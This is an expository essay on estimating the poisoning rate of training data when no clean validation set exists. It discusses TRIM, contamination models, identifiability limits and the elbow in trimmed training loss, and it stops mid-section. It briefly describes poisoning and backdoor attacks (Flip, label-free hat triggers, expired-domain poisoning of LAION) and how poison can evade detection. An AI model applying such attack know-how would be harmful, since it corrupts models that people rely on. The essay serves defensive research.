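# Estimating the Poisoning Rate of a Training Set Without Clean Validation Data

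## What the poisoning rate is and why defences ask for it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds false examples or alters existing ones so that the trained model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. Many defences try to find and remove the poisoned examples, and many of these require the defender to set how much of the data to remove. The right amount depends on the poisoning rate, which is the fraction of the training set that the attacker added or altered, but the defender rarely knows this rate.

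A training set consists of examples that pair an input with a correct answer, such as a patient's age, weight and genes with the dose of a drug that suited that patient. The task is called regression if the answer is a number and classification if it is a category. A loss function measures how far the model's prediction is from the recorded answer. Regression usually uses the squared difference, and its average over a data set is the mean squared error (MSE). Training searches for model parameters that make the average loss on the training set small. A low training loss is weak evidence that the model will predict well on new data, because a flexible model can memorise its examples. Practitioners therefore hold back a validation set to compare settings and a test set to measure the final result.

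The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates poisoning attacks that make a model worse on nearly everything, called availability attacks, from those that change its output on a few chosen inputs. Backdoors are in the second group. The model learns to misbehave when an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph, and works normally otherwise. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAGE* that a backdoor does not show up in ordinary performance figures, as an availability attack would, because clean test data never contain the trigger.

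Regression is the central case here, and one example is predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow range of safe doses. To help predict the right dose, 59 contributors pooled patient records, each supplying an average of 1.7% of the data. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, added 2% of poison, about as much data as one average contributor supplied. Across seven kinds of regression model, the median of the mean absolute error rose from 8.49 to 11.07. About a fifth fewer patients had a predicted dose within 20% of the correct one.

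### Two ways of counting

If an attacker adds 40 poisoned records to 1,000 clean ones, the poison makes up 3.85% of the training set (40 of 1,040), but the ratio of poisoned to clean records is 4% (40 to 1,000). The literature calls both figures the poisoning rate, and the symbol ε can stand for either. The definition above is the share of the whole set, which Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) also use in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, use both quantities and give them separate symbols. With n clean points and p poisoned ones, they write α = p/n for the ratio to clean data, so the share of the whole is α/(1+α).

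The distinction matters when a defender enters the rate into a program. In the version of the TRIM defence that Müller and colleagues print, the algorithm keeps N/(1+ε̂) points out of a contaminated set of N, where ε̂ is the rate the defender assumes. That formula is correct only if ε̂ is the ratio of poisoned to clean points. With 1,000 clean points and 40 poisoned ones, for example, it keeps 1,040/1.04 = 1,000 points. Their rate of 0.04 is therefore 3.85% of the whole set. For rates up to 0.10, the two measures differ by less than one percentage point, but the gap grows at higher rates. Suppose 250 of 1,250 points are poisoned and the defender enters 0.20, the poisoned share of the whole set. The program keeps 1,042 points, though only 1,000 are clean, so at least 42 poisoned points remain.

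A defender who knows nothing about the attacker has to consider poisoning rates from 0.01% to 20%, which differ by a factor of 2,000, and possibly higher ones. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work seldom went above 20% of the training set, because it assumed that an attacker controls only a small part of a crowd or a network. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think larger shares are realistic when the data come from sensors, since many devices of the same make have the same weakness. The 0.01% figure comes from a demonstration, cited by Han and colleagues, that an attacker could have controlled that share of LAION-400M, a web-scale collection of captioned images, by buying expired internet domains, and that this could have been enough for a targeted attack.

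### The contamination model

Statisticians were working on bad data long before anyone poisoned a neural network, and their standard description goes back to Peter Huber in 1964. Let P be the distribution of clean examples and Q any other distribution. The training data come from the mixture

(1−ε)P + εQ.

*Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) describes the mechanism behind the formula. Each observation is drawn independently, from P with probability 1−ε and from Q otherwise, so the number of bad points is random. With 1,040 draws and ε at 3.85%, the expected number is 40 and the standard deviation is about 6, so sets with 34 or 46 bad points are not unusual. A defence that deletes points needs the share of bad points in the actual training set, which can differ slightly from the model's ε.

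Huber's adversary is fairly weak because it picks Q without seeing the clean sample and can only add points. Diakonikolas and Kane, in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), define a strong contamination model in which the adversary inspects the whole sample and replaces up to a fraction ε of it with arbitrary points. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) lists adapting to the data and removing good points as the two advantages this gives the adversary.

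Real poisoning attackers vary in which of these powers they have. The most knowledgeable attacker in Jagielski and colleagues' study sees all the training data but only injects new points. In the image attacks Han and colleagues study, the attacker replaces existing pictures with subtly altered copies. A perfect filter could delete those copies but not restore the originals.

### TRIM

Jagielski and colleagues designed TRIM for linear regression. It fits the model only to the points that the model can fit well, on the assumption that poison strong enough to do damage will have a noticeably high loss. It minimises a trimmed loss, which is the average loss over the points that remain after the highest-loss ones are removed. A good model would show which points to remove, but the poison prevents TRIM from getting a good model first. TRIM therefore alternates between fitting the model and choosing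 which points to keep. Given 1,040 points and the information that 40 are poisoned, it runs as follows.

1. Draw 1,000 of the 1,040 points at random. On average this draw includes 38 or 39 of the poisoned ones.
2. Fit the regression to the 1,000 points.
3. Use the fitted model to predict the answer for all 1,040 points, and compute the loss of each.
4. Keep the 1,000 points with the lowest loss.
5. Refit the regression to those points and return to step 3. Stop when the trimmed loss no longer changes.

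The poisoned points skew the first fit, but the clean majority keeps it roughly right. Poisoned points then tend to have larger losses than clean ones, and some of them drop out. The next fit is less skewed, and more of them drop out. A clean point that the random draw excluded can return in any round, because step 3 scores every point again.

Step 4 picks the subset with the lowest loss for the current model, and step 5 picks the best model for that subset, so the trimmed loss can never rise. Because there are only finitely many subsets, the procedure must end. In practice, TRIM stopped within a few dozen rounds. It may stop at a local minimum, a solution that no single step improves even though a better one exists, and no known efficient method guarantees finding the best one.

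Jagielski and colleagues prove a bound for that best solution that depends on the poisoning rate. Suppose TRIM keeps n points, where n is the true number of clean ones. The set of all clean points is one of the subsets it could have chosen, so the trimmed loss at the optimum cannot exceed the loss that an ordinary model reaches on clean data alone. At most p = αn of the kept points are poisoned, so at least (1−α)n are clean. Even if all the loss came from these clean points, their mean squared error would be at most 1/(1−α) times the loss of the clean model. With 20 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, the factor is 1.25.

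If TRIM keeps more than n points, the argument fails because every subset of that size contains poison. If it keeps fewer, a similar bound still holds, but it covers fewer clean points and the factor is larger.

TRIM did much better in experiments than the bound guarantees. Jagielski and colleagues tested it on Warfarin doses, interest rates on loans and house prices, with poison making up 4% to 20% of the training set. Against their strongest attack, its test error stayed within 1% of that of a model trained without poison. Huber regression, an older method that gives large errors less weight, sometimes did worse than no defence. But TRIM takes the number of attack points as an input, and Jagielski and colleagues gave it the true number. Müller and colleagues object that this amounts to consulting an oracle.

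### When the assumed rate is wrong

Müller and colleagues then tested what happens when the defender doesn't know the true poisoning rate. They poisoned the same three datasets (Warfarin, loans and housing) at ε = 0.04 with their own attack, Flip. Flip copies realistic inputs and moves each answer to the opposite end of the permitted range, choosing the cases where this changes the answer most. For example, a patient who needs a very low dose appears in the data with the highest one. The researchers ran TRIM on each poisoned dataset with ε̂ set to 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, trained regression models on the points it kept, and measured the MSE on separate test data.

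Averaged over data sets and models, the test error was lowest when ε̂ was 0.04, the true value, and rose when ε̂ was lower or higher. The reasons for the rise differ between the two cases and are easy to see with the set of 1,040 points.

At ε̂ = 0.02, TRIM keeps 1,020 points. Only 1,000 points are clean, so however well the algorithm ranks them, it keeps at least 20 poisoned ones, which still distort the fit. Each of Flip's points does a lot of harm because its answer is as wrong as the permitted range allows.

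At ε̂ = 0.10, TRIM keeps about 945 points, so even if it removes all the poison, it must also remove at least 55 clean points. It drops the clean points that the current model predicts worst, which are likely to be unusual ones, such as a patient with a rare gene variant or a house unlike its neighbours. The model is then trained on a less varied population than the one it will be applied to, and Müller and colleagues attribute the higher test error to this mismatch.

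The experiment is evidence against blindly guessing high, even for a cautious defender who would accept losing some data. Müller and colleagues draw that conclusion and propose iTrim, which runs TRIM at a series of assumed rates and uses the training loss to pick one. But the experiment covers only one attack at one rate, and its result is an average over three data sets, so overestimating may do almost no harm on one of them.

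If nobody has attacked, ε is zero, and any ε̂ above zero throws away good data for no benefit. Müller and colleagues formally require that a defence not spoil an unpoisoned data set. The problem extends well beyond regression. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) filter collections of images and captions for a defender who does not know whether any poison is present. They reject a fixed removal fraction because it could discard too many clean examples or miss poisoned ones. As with TRIM, the score, whether a loss or some other measure of suspicion, only ranks the examples, and the cutoff has to come from something else.

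### What clean validation data would allow

If the defender had a few hundred examples known to be free of poison, choosing ε̂ for an availability attack would be routine. They would run TRIM at each candidate rate and keep the rate whose model did best on those examples. The test-error curve of Müller and colleagues in effect shows the results of this procedure. The procedure would not be enough for a backdoor attack, because a model that has learned the trigger can score as well on clean examples as one that has not.

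Splitting the data set at random, the usual way to get validation data, fails here because the held-out records come from the same untrusted source as the rest. If the defender sets aside a fifth of the 1,040 records, those 208 will contain eight poisoned ones on average. Müller and colleagues therefore assume that any validation split contains poison, and they rule out conventional validation for choosing ε̂.

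Some defences assume that a separate trusted set exists. Han and colleagues report that published methods call for between 100 and 10,000 verified examples. These sets must also contain almost no poison. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested a detector that uses 100 clean images to find poisoned ones. When they replaced one of the clean images with a poisoned one, the share of poison it caught fell from 99.95% to 3.11%. A method for removing backdoors held the attack's success rate to 13% with 1,000 clean images, but the rate went back up to 82% when eight of the images were poisoned.

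Checking by hand does not reliably give that purity. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each of them 1,000 small photographs, a tenth of them poisoned. The inspectors caught about 92% of the poison when the attack had changed only the labels, but missed more than 86% when it had changed only the pixels, which is hardly better than guessing. They also flagged 9% of the clean pictures as poisoned. A table of Warfarin doses may be even harder to check by eye, because nobody can tell from a glance at a patient's record that the dose is wrong, and the relation between patient and dose is what the model was supposed to learn from the data.

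## What a contaminated data set can and cannot reveal about its rate

A defender without clean data must infer the poisoning rate from the contaminated records alone. Even unlimited records would not determine the rate, because a source with no poison and a different source with plenty of poison can produce exactly the same data. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don’t need to know the corruption level*, give a small example. Suppose 90% of the recorded values are zero and the other 10% all equal the same positive number. The source may produce the positive value one time in ten, with no attack, or it may produce only zeros, with an attacker inserting the rest, which makes the poisoning rate 10%.

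Poisoning rates between 0% and 10% also fit a data set with 90% zeros and 10% positive values. If the source produces the positive value 5% of the time, an attacker who inserts only positive values needs a rate of 5.3% to bring the total to 10%. Rates above 10% fit too, because an attacker can insert zeros along with the positive values. Collecting more records would only make the estimates of the 90% and 10% shares more precise.

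To put this in terms of the contamination model, write P0 for the distribution of the contaminated data, so that

P0 = (1−ε)P + εQ.

A large enough data set determines P0 but not ε, P or Q. If the clean distribution P is unrestricted, the choice P = P0 and ε = 0 always fits. The poison could also have the same distribution as the clean data if nothing restricts Q, and then every rate fits. Without assumptions about P and Q, ε is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the data does not determine it.

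In the Warfarin data, for example, 40 of 1,040 records might pair an ordinary-looking patient with the highest permitted dose. An attack like Flip would produce such records, but so would a rare gene variant that the table doesn't list. Someone who knows the pharmacology may find one explanation far more likely, but that knowledge comes from outside the data.

Backdoors raise the same difficulty. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to answer "cat" when a picture contained a hat. Yet a cat in a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label, so a detector has no clear reason to flag it. Some triggers exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph, for example, can make an ordinary ImageNet model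 answer "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defence must assume something about the clean data or about the attack. Their own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, meaning that adding a training example with that feature changes the model's output most. TRIM assumes instead that harmful poison has a noticeably high loss.

### The smallest rate that fits a model

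A defender who fits a regression model already assumes that P belongs, at least approximately, to some family of distributions Pθ with parameters θ. The defender can then work out how much of the data an attacker must have changed if the clean data came from that family.

The usual measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If P0 lies within a distance ε of Pθ, an attacker could have turned Pθ into P0 by removing a share ε of the data and putting other data in its place. The smallest rate compatible with the family is therefore

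ε0 = min over θ of dTV(P0, Pθ).

Dewaskar, Tosh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustifying Likelihoods by Optimistically Re-weighting Data*, call this the degree of misspecification, and their method, OWL, searches for it. Unlike ε, the degree of misspecification depends only on P0 and the model family, so the defender can in principle learn it from contaminated data.

ε0 can depend heavily on which clean sources the family includes. For the data with 90% zeros, ε0 is 10% if the family contains only the source that always produces zero. If the family includes every source that produces the positive value with some fixed probability, ε0 is zero, because the source with probability 0.1 fits the data perfectly.

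If the clean distribution is a member Pθ* of the family, ε0 cannot exceed the attacker's true rate ε. In that case P0 − Pθ* = ε(Q − Pθ*), so the distance between P0 and Pθ* is ε times the distance between Q and Pθ*. The distance between Q and Pθ* is at most 1, so P0 is within ε of Pθ*.

However, ε0 can easily be lower than the true rate. Suppose the clean data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 10% of the data are poison from a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The distance between these two distributions is 0.68, so the contaminated data are only 6.8% away from the clean distribution. A normal distribution with a mean of about 0.08 fits better, at 5.5%. So ε0 is little more than half the true rate, partly because some of the poison looks like clean data and partly because the fitted mean has shifted towards the poison. A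 defender who trusted ε0 would remove too little data and accept a slightly wrong mean.

ε0 can also exceed the true poisoning rate. If the right dose is a curved function of weight and the family contains only straight lines, ε0 is above zero even when nobody has poisoned the data.

### What a clean reference sample adds

Suppose the defender also had a clean sample large enough to determine P exactly. The rate would still not be identifiable, as Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, point out. Take any share γ of the clean data and call it poison:

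P0 = (1−ε−γ)P + (ε+γ)Q′,

where Q′ is a blend of Q and P. This describes the data just as well, and one could go on until the whole data set counts as poison. Blanchard and his co-authors therefore look for the smallest rate that explains the difference between P0 and P. It equals the true rate if Q contains no hidden portion of P, that is, if nobody could write Q as a mixture of P and something else. Later work calls this condition irreducibility. The general problem of estimating how much of a mixture comes from a known component is mixture-proportion estimation, and almost every method for it relies on irreducibility, according to Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*.

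For every set S of possible records, the method divides S's share of the contaminated data by S's share of the clean data. The lowest ratio over all sets is the largest possible clean share of the contaminated data. Suppose half the clean patients need a mid-range dose and the attacker never inserts a record with such a dose. In a training set with 1,000 clean and 40 poisoned records, mid-range doses make up 500 of 1,040 records, or 48.1%. The ratio is 0.481/0.5, or 96.15%, which leaves a poisoning rate of 3.85%. The method recovers the true rate here because the clean data include a kind of record that the attacker never inserts.

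In the example with two bell curves, that region is the far left tail. The ratio falls towards 0.9 there, so a reference sample would in principle reveal the full 10%, whereas the normal family alone gave 5.5%. But the sample would have to be large, because few records lie so far out.

Irreducibility fails if part of the poison has the same distribution as the clean data. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting bias; in the notation used here, the smallest rate is ε(1−κ), where κ is the largest share of Q that could be a copy of P. If ten of the 40 poisoned records look like draws from the clean population, the estimate is 30 in 1,040, or 2.9%. This error may be tolerable for a defender, since such records do little harm by themselves.

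Zhu and colleagues also show that a weaker condition is enough if the defender knows how reliable the data are in one region. Suppose a specialist establishes that 90% of the records for one group of patients are genuine. If that group makes up 10% of the reference sample and 10.7% of the contaminated data, the overall clean share is 0.9 × 10.7/10, or about 96%. This works even if every region contains poison.

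With finite samples, the defender can prove a lower bound on the rate but generally not a useful upper bound. Any rule that flags suspicious records can supply the lower bound. If it flags 1% of the reference sample and 4% of the contaminated data, the rate must be at least (0.04 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or 3.0%, less a margin for sampling error. The rate equals this bound if the rule catches every poisoned record and is higher if it misses some. Blanchard and colleagues prove that such lower bounds hold whatever the distributions are, but that no useful upper bound does unless there are only finitely many possible records. The poison may be arbitrarily hard to tell from clean data, so a defender can never be sure that there is none.

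*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (Vejling, Pandey et al., 2025) turns the lower bound into a test for buyers of data. In the main experiment, a buyer has 100 trusted retinal images and receives a sample of 40 images from each of ten sellers. The buyer sets a tolerance, such as 10% contamination, and wants to reject sellers whose data exceeds it.

1. Use 60 of the trusted images to train a score for how typical an image is.
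2. Score the other 40 trusted images and the seller's 40.
3. Give each of the seller's images a p-value: one plus the number of trusted images that look no more typical than it does, divided by 41.
4. Count how many of the seller's p-values lie above a chosen cutoff, and reject the seller if so low a count would be improbable at the tolerated rate.

The p-values of clean images are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of contaminated images should be near 0. With a cutoff of 0.5, a clean sample of 40 images would have about 20 p-values above the cutoff. If a seller's sample of 40 has only 16, the estimated contamination rate is 1 − 16/20, or 20%.

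When the sellers' true rates ranged evenly from 0 to 100%, this version of the test caught 91% of the sellers above the tolerated rate when that rate was zero, 81% when it was 10% and 70% when it was 20%. In a separate trial with half the sellers exactly at the tolerated rate, an average of 5% to 11% of the rejections were wrong, against a target of 10%. But the average seller in the first trial had a contamination rate of 50%. At a rate of 4%, a sample of 40 would contain one or two bad images, and about one clean image in 40 gets the lowest possible p-value by chance. At these sample sizes the test can identify a heavily contaminated seller, but it has little chance of detecting the rates that matter in most poisoning attacks. It also needs the 100 trusted images, which most defenders lack.

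### A good model without a guarantee

A defender might want to estimate the poisoning rate, to train a model close to the one clean data would have given, or to guarantee a limit on how far the trained model is from that clean-data model. Not knowing the rate affects these aims very differently.

Fitting a good model may not require knowing the poisoning rate. Suppose an attacker adds a share ε of arbitrary values to normal data with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The sample median can be computed without knowing ε, and its error for n records is of order 1/√n + ε, which is the best order any method can achieve. Jain and colleagues give a general way to adapt robust estimators so that they don't need the rate, though this increases the error by a constant factor.

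The guarantee is harder to get. It usually takes the form of a confidence interval, a range computed from the data that contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%, whatever the attacker does. The median's error bound contains ε, so a defender who doesn't know ε cannot compute the interval from it. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, show how severe this problem can be with a version of the 90% example in which every value is 0 or 1. The true frequency of 1s may be 0.1 with no poison, or 0 with 10% poison. Any valid interval must include both values, so it is at least 0.1 long however many records there are. But if every record is 0, the interval can be very short, because inserting poison cannot remove the 1s that a source with a higher frequency would have produced.

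Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, work out the cost for normal data. If ε is known, the best interval for the mean has a length of order

1/√n + ε.

If the defender knows only that ε is at most 5%, the best possible order is

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

At a true rate of 1%, the first expression equals 0.02 and the second 0.80 for 10,000 records, and they equal 0.011 and 0.73 for a million. When there is no poison, a defender who knows this can halve the interval with four times as many records, but one who doesn't know it has to raise the number of records to the fourth power, from 10,000 to 10^16.

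These expressions leave out constant factors, which matter a lot here. The table gives values from Luo and Gao's explicit formulas for 95% intervals, in units of the clean data's standard deviation. The fourth column uses the ordinary median interval with the 5% cap in place of the unknown rate. The last column gives the guaranteed length of their adaptive interval, which shrinks when the data contain less poison.

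| Records | True rate | Rate known | Cap of 5% known: median interval | Cap of 5% known: adaptive interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.12 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.06 | 0.26 | 1.8 |

The adaptive interval has the best possible order, but its guarantee would be better than the cruder median interval's only at sample sizes far larger than any real data set. In practice, the guarantee therefore depends mostly on the cap on the poisoning rate. With a million records, lowering the cap from 5% to 2.5% would shorten the median interval from 0.26 to about 0.14, but the defender needs a reason from outside the data to believe the lower cap. If the cap is as low as 1/√n, or 0.1% for a million records, not knowing the exact rate no longer changes the order of the interval's length.

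Some error is unavoidable, because an attacker can make shifted data look clean. Suppose the true mean is a small positive number r, and an attacker who controls 5% of the data wants the whole set to look like clean data with mean 0. If φ is the standard normal density, the poison needs the density 20φ(x) − 19φ(x−r). This is negative far out in the right tail, where adding poison cannot remove the surplus of large values. But values that large are so rare that a sample of ordinary size is unlikely to contain any. In a million records, an attacker can hide a shift of about 0.01 standard deviations this way, which is ten times the standard error of the mean for clean data.

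With heavier-tailed distributions, an attacker can make a shift impossible to detect. If the clean data follow the Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off more slowly than the normal distribution's, the density the poison would need is never negative for shifts up to 0.05. No amount of data would then expose the shift, so the interval cannot shrink to zero even if every record is clean. The same is true of normal data if the attacker can also remove good records. An attacker who can replace 5% of the data can hide a shift of about 0.125 standard deviations, however large the data set.

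Stronger assumptions about the poison allow shorter confidence intervals. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) studies contamination that enters before measurement, for example when cells of the wrong type get into a sample and the laboratory then measures every cell with the same instrument. The bad records may have any mean, but they have the same normal noise as the good ones. If the defender knows the size of that noise but not ε, the best interval for the good records' mean has a length of order n^(−1/4) plus a term that grows roughly as √ε. With a million clean records, n^(−1/4) is 0.03, compared with 0.001 for 1/√n. If the size of the noise is also unknown, the length shrinks no faster than n^(−1/8), which is 0.18 for the same number of records. Point estimates of the mean achieve the same order of accuracy whether or not ε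 is known.

With many variables, not knowing the rate also makes computation harder. In *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) look for a region that contains the true mean of normal data with d variables. The region's best possible diameter is of order √(d/n) + ε if the rate is known and 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) if it is not. They prove that a broad class of algorithms, those that use the data only through approximate averages, cannot efficiently reach the best diameter for an unknown rate. To get a diameter of order 1/√m, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many averages or a precision that requires a number of records of order d raised to a multiple of m. Halving the diameter therefore multiplies the exponent of d by four. Efficient algorithms can still estimate the mean itself with essentially the best accuracy when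 the rate is unknown.

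## Why the training loss bends at the true rate

If harmful poison has a noticeably high loss, as TRIM assumes, the defender can estimate the poisoning rate from the training loss. The defender runs TRIM at a series of assumed rates ε̂ and plots the average loss of the points it keeps in each run. While ε̂ is below the true rate ε, each increase removes poisoned points with very high losses, and the average falls fast. Once the poison is gone, further increases remove only clean points, and the average falls slowly. The curve should therefore bend at ε̂ = ε.

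Müller and colleagues found such a bend in the Warfarin data, which they had poisoned at a rate of 0.04. The training loss of a kernel ridge regression, a flexible non-linear model, was high at assumed rates of 0 and 0.02, almost zero at 0.04, and hardly lower at higher rates. They describe the curve as two straight lines that meet at a kink, and they found a similar curve for the loan data. They explain the kink only informally, but a short derivation shows what it depends on.

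### The curve for a fixed model

Suppose first that the model stays the same whatever the defender trims. Sort the training points by loss, and let q(u) be the loss that a share u of the points do not exceed, so that q(0.5) is the median loss. Statisticians call q the quantile function. Trimming a share ε̂ keeps the points from 0 to 1−ε̂ in this order, and their average loss is

L(ε̂) = (1/(1−ε̂)) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1−ε̂.

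*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) gives the corresponding formula for the average of the highest values instead of the lowest. With a finite data set, the integral is the ordinary average of the losses that remain if ε̂ corresponds to a whole number of points.

Differentiating gives the slope of the curve:

L′(ε̂) = (L(ε̂) − q(1−ε̂)) / (1−ε̂).

Here q(1−ε̂) is the highest loss among the points still in the set. It cannot be lower than their average loss, so the slope is never positive. The curve falls steeply when the next point removed has a loss far above that average.

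L has no jumps, so the slope can jump only where q does. If every poisoned point has a higher loss than every clean one, the clean points fill the range from 0 to 1−ε, and q jumps at 1−ε. The slope of the curve then changes at ε̂ = ε by

(lowest poison loss − highest clean loss) / (1−ε).

This gap is the strictest form of the separation condition. The formula does not include the average poison loss. If the poison losses begin where the clean ones end, the slope does not jump at ε, however high that average is.

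In a finite data set q is a step function, so a jump means a step much larger than its neighbours. Poison can cause one, but so can other things. *Robust Bregman Clustering* (2018) uses the same kind of curve in the other direction. It increases the number of points kept and looks for where the clustering loss suddenly starts to climb. An abrupt increase can mean that outliers have begun to enter, but it can also mean that a small genuine cluster has, if the model has too few clusters to represent it.

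The derivation does not depend on squared error. *Robust Model Selection for Finite Mixture of Regression Models Through Trimming* (2019), for example, trims the observations with the lowest likelihood under the fitted model.

### A worked example

Suppose 40 of 1,000 training records are poisoned, so ε = 0.04. Müller and colleagues scaled all answers to between 0 and 1, and most of their models had a mean squared error of about 0.003 without poison. Suppose also that every clean record has a loss of 0.003 and every poisoned one has a loss of 0.5, or an error of 0.71 on that scale.

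- At ε̂ = 0, the average is 0.96 × 0.003 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.0229.
- At ε̂ = 0.02, half the poison is left, and the average is (0.96 × 0.003 + 0.02 × 0.5)/0.98 = 0.0131.
- At ε̂ = 0.04, only clean records are left. The average is 0.0030 and stays there.

In a program that counts poison relative to the clean data, the same bend appears at 40/960, or 0.0417.

The steep part looks like a straight line, but it isn't quite one. With a for the clean loss and b for the poison loss, its equation is

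L(ε̂) = a + (b−a)(ε−ε̂)/(1−ε̂).

The denominator shrinks as the defender trims, so the curve steepens by a factor of 1/(1−ε)² between ε̂ = 0 and ε̂ = ε. At a poisoning rate of 4%, the slope goes from −0.48 to −0.52, a difference too small to notice on a plot. At 20%, the slope would steepen by 56%, and the line would look curved.

The steep part is also nearly straight only if the poisoned points have similar losses. If their losses were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, the curve would still start at 0.0229 and reach 0.0030 at the true rate, but it would pass through 0.0101 at ε̂ = 0.02. The points with the highest losses would be removed first, so the curve would start to flatten before the bend. Flip probably produces fairly similar losses, because it moves each answer to the far end of the permitted range.

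The loss falls by a factor of about eight in the example, whereas Müller and colleagues report a fall of several orders of magnitude. On their scale, a squared error cannot exceed 1 if the prediction stays within the permitted range, so 4% poison can add at most about 0.04 to the average loss. For the loss to fall a hundredfold, the clean training loss would have to be below about 0.0004. That is possible for kernel ridge regression, which can fit its training data much more closely than new data.

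### What refitting changes

TRIM refits the model at every assumed rate, so the losses themselves change along the curve. Write θ for the model's parameters and L(θ, ε̂) for the trimmed loss of model θ. If TRIM always finds the best solution, the training-loss curve is

V(ε̂) = min over θ of L(θ, ε̂).

A small increase in ε̂ removes some points and also moves the best θ a little. But L is flat in θ at its minimum, so a small move in θ changes the loss only in proportion to the square of the move. The slope of V is therefore the slope of the fixed-model curve for the current best θ. In economics, this result is called the envelope theorem. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the formula holds for any set of options, wherever V has a well-defined slope. V has no single slope at the bend, but the formula applies on either side of it.

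The effect of refitting can be calculated for the simplest regression model, which predicts the same number for everyone. Suppose all 40 poisoned answers lie 0.71 above the clean average. Fitting the model to all 1,000 records raises its prediction above the clean average by 4% of that distance and lowers the loss from 0.0229 to 0.0221. At ε̂ = 0.02, with half the poison removed, refitting lowers the loss from 0.0131 to 0.0129, about a quarter of the earlier reduction. At ε̂ = 0.04, refitting has no effect.

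The bend persists after refitting only if separation holds for all models near the clean fit, because the models fitted just before the bend are still trained on some poison. In *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026) state the condition that every good loss is below every corrupted loss for every model in a region around the right one. They call this an idealised model, but they expect something like it because good losses become small near the right solution, while those of badly corrupted points stay large.

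The effect of refitting is much larger if the model can fit the poison without losing accuracy on the clean data. Müller and colleagues found that non-linear models could do this with StatP, an older attack that puts its points in corners of the input space where real data are rare. The poison may then raise the training loss only slightly, even at ε̂ = 0.

The best fit can also switch abruptly from one model to another. Suppose one candidate model partly fits the poisoned points and another fits only the clean ones. Without trimming, the first may have the lower loss. As trimming removes the poison, the second model's loss falls faster, and at some ε̂ it drops below the first's. V is continuous there but becomes steeper, because it now follows the second model's loss. A switch between exact minima therefore cannot make the curve turn from steep to flat.

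TRIM, however, may stop at a local minimum. If it finds a poor solution at one assumed rate and a good one at the next, the plotted loss drops suddenly for reasons unrelated to ε. If the good solution comes first, the loss can rise. García-Escudero, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Choice of trimming proportion and number of clusters in robust clustering*, acknowledge the same problem with comparable curves in cluster analysis, where the algorithm also starts from random guesses. They add that reading such curves takes careful visual inspection and subjective decisions.

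### Why the lowest point of the curve is no use

In the worked example, the curve is flat beyond ε only because all clean records have the same loss. Real clean losses vary, so removing the highest ones also lowers the average. The last column of the table assumes that errors on clean records are normally distributed with the same mean square, 0.003.

| Assumed rate | Loss if clean losses are equal | Loss if clean errors are normal |
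|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0229 | 0.0229 |
| 0.02 | 0.0131 | 0.0131 |
| 0.04 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| 0.06 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
| 0.08 | 0.0030 | 0.0024 |
| 0.10 | 0.0030 | 0.0022 |

Between 0.04 and 0.10, the training loss falls by 28% although no poison is left to remove. It falls only because the model has fewer hard cases to predict. In the experiment by Müller and colleagues, the test error rose over this range.

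A data set without major outliers shows the same decline from the start. *Nonparametric framework for the definition, adaptive detection and probabilistic interpretation of outliers* (2026) applies a trimmed clustering method to one such data set, measurements of the Old Faithful geyser. The fit improves almost linearly as the method trims more points, with no clear elbow.

A defender who picked the rate with the lowest training loss would therefore always pick the highest rate on the list. If the defender trims enough records, there are no more left than the model has parameters, and a linear regression can usually fit them perfectly.

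Maximum likelihood has the same problem. *A model where the Least Trimmed Squares estimator is maximum likelihood* (Berenguer-Rico, Johansen and Nielsen, 2021) studies an older estimator that minimises the same trimmed loss as TRIM. In its model, the good points have normally distributed errors, and the outliers' errors lie beyond the largest or smallest of these. If the number of good points is also estimated by maximum likelihood, the estimate is always the smallest number allowed. The model gives each outlier its own distribution, which can fit that point perfectly, so treating another point as an outlier always improves the likelihood, and only the change of slope is left as a guide to the rate.

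### The premises of an elbow rule

An elbow rule takes the bend as its estimate of ε. The argument for doing so needs six premises.

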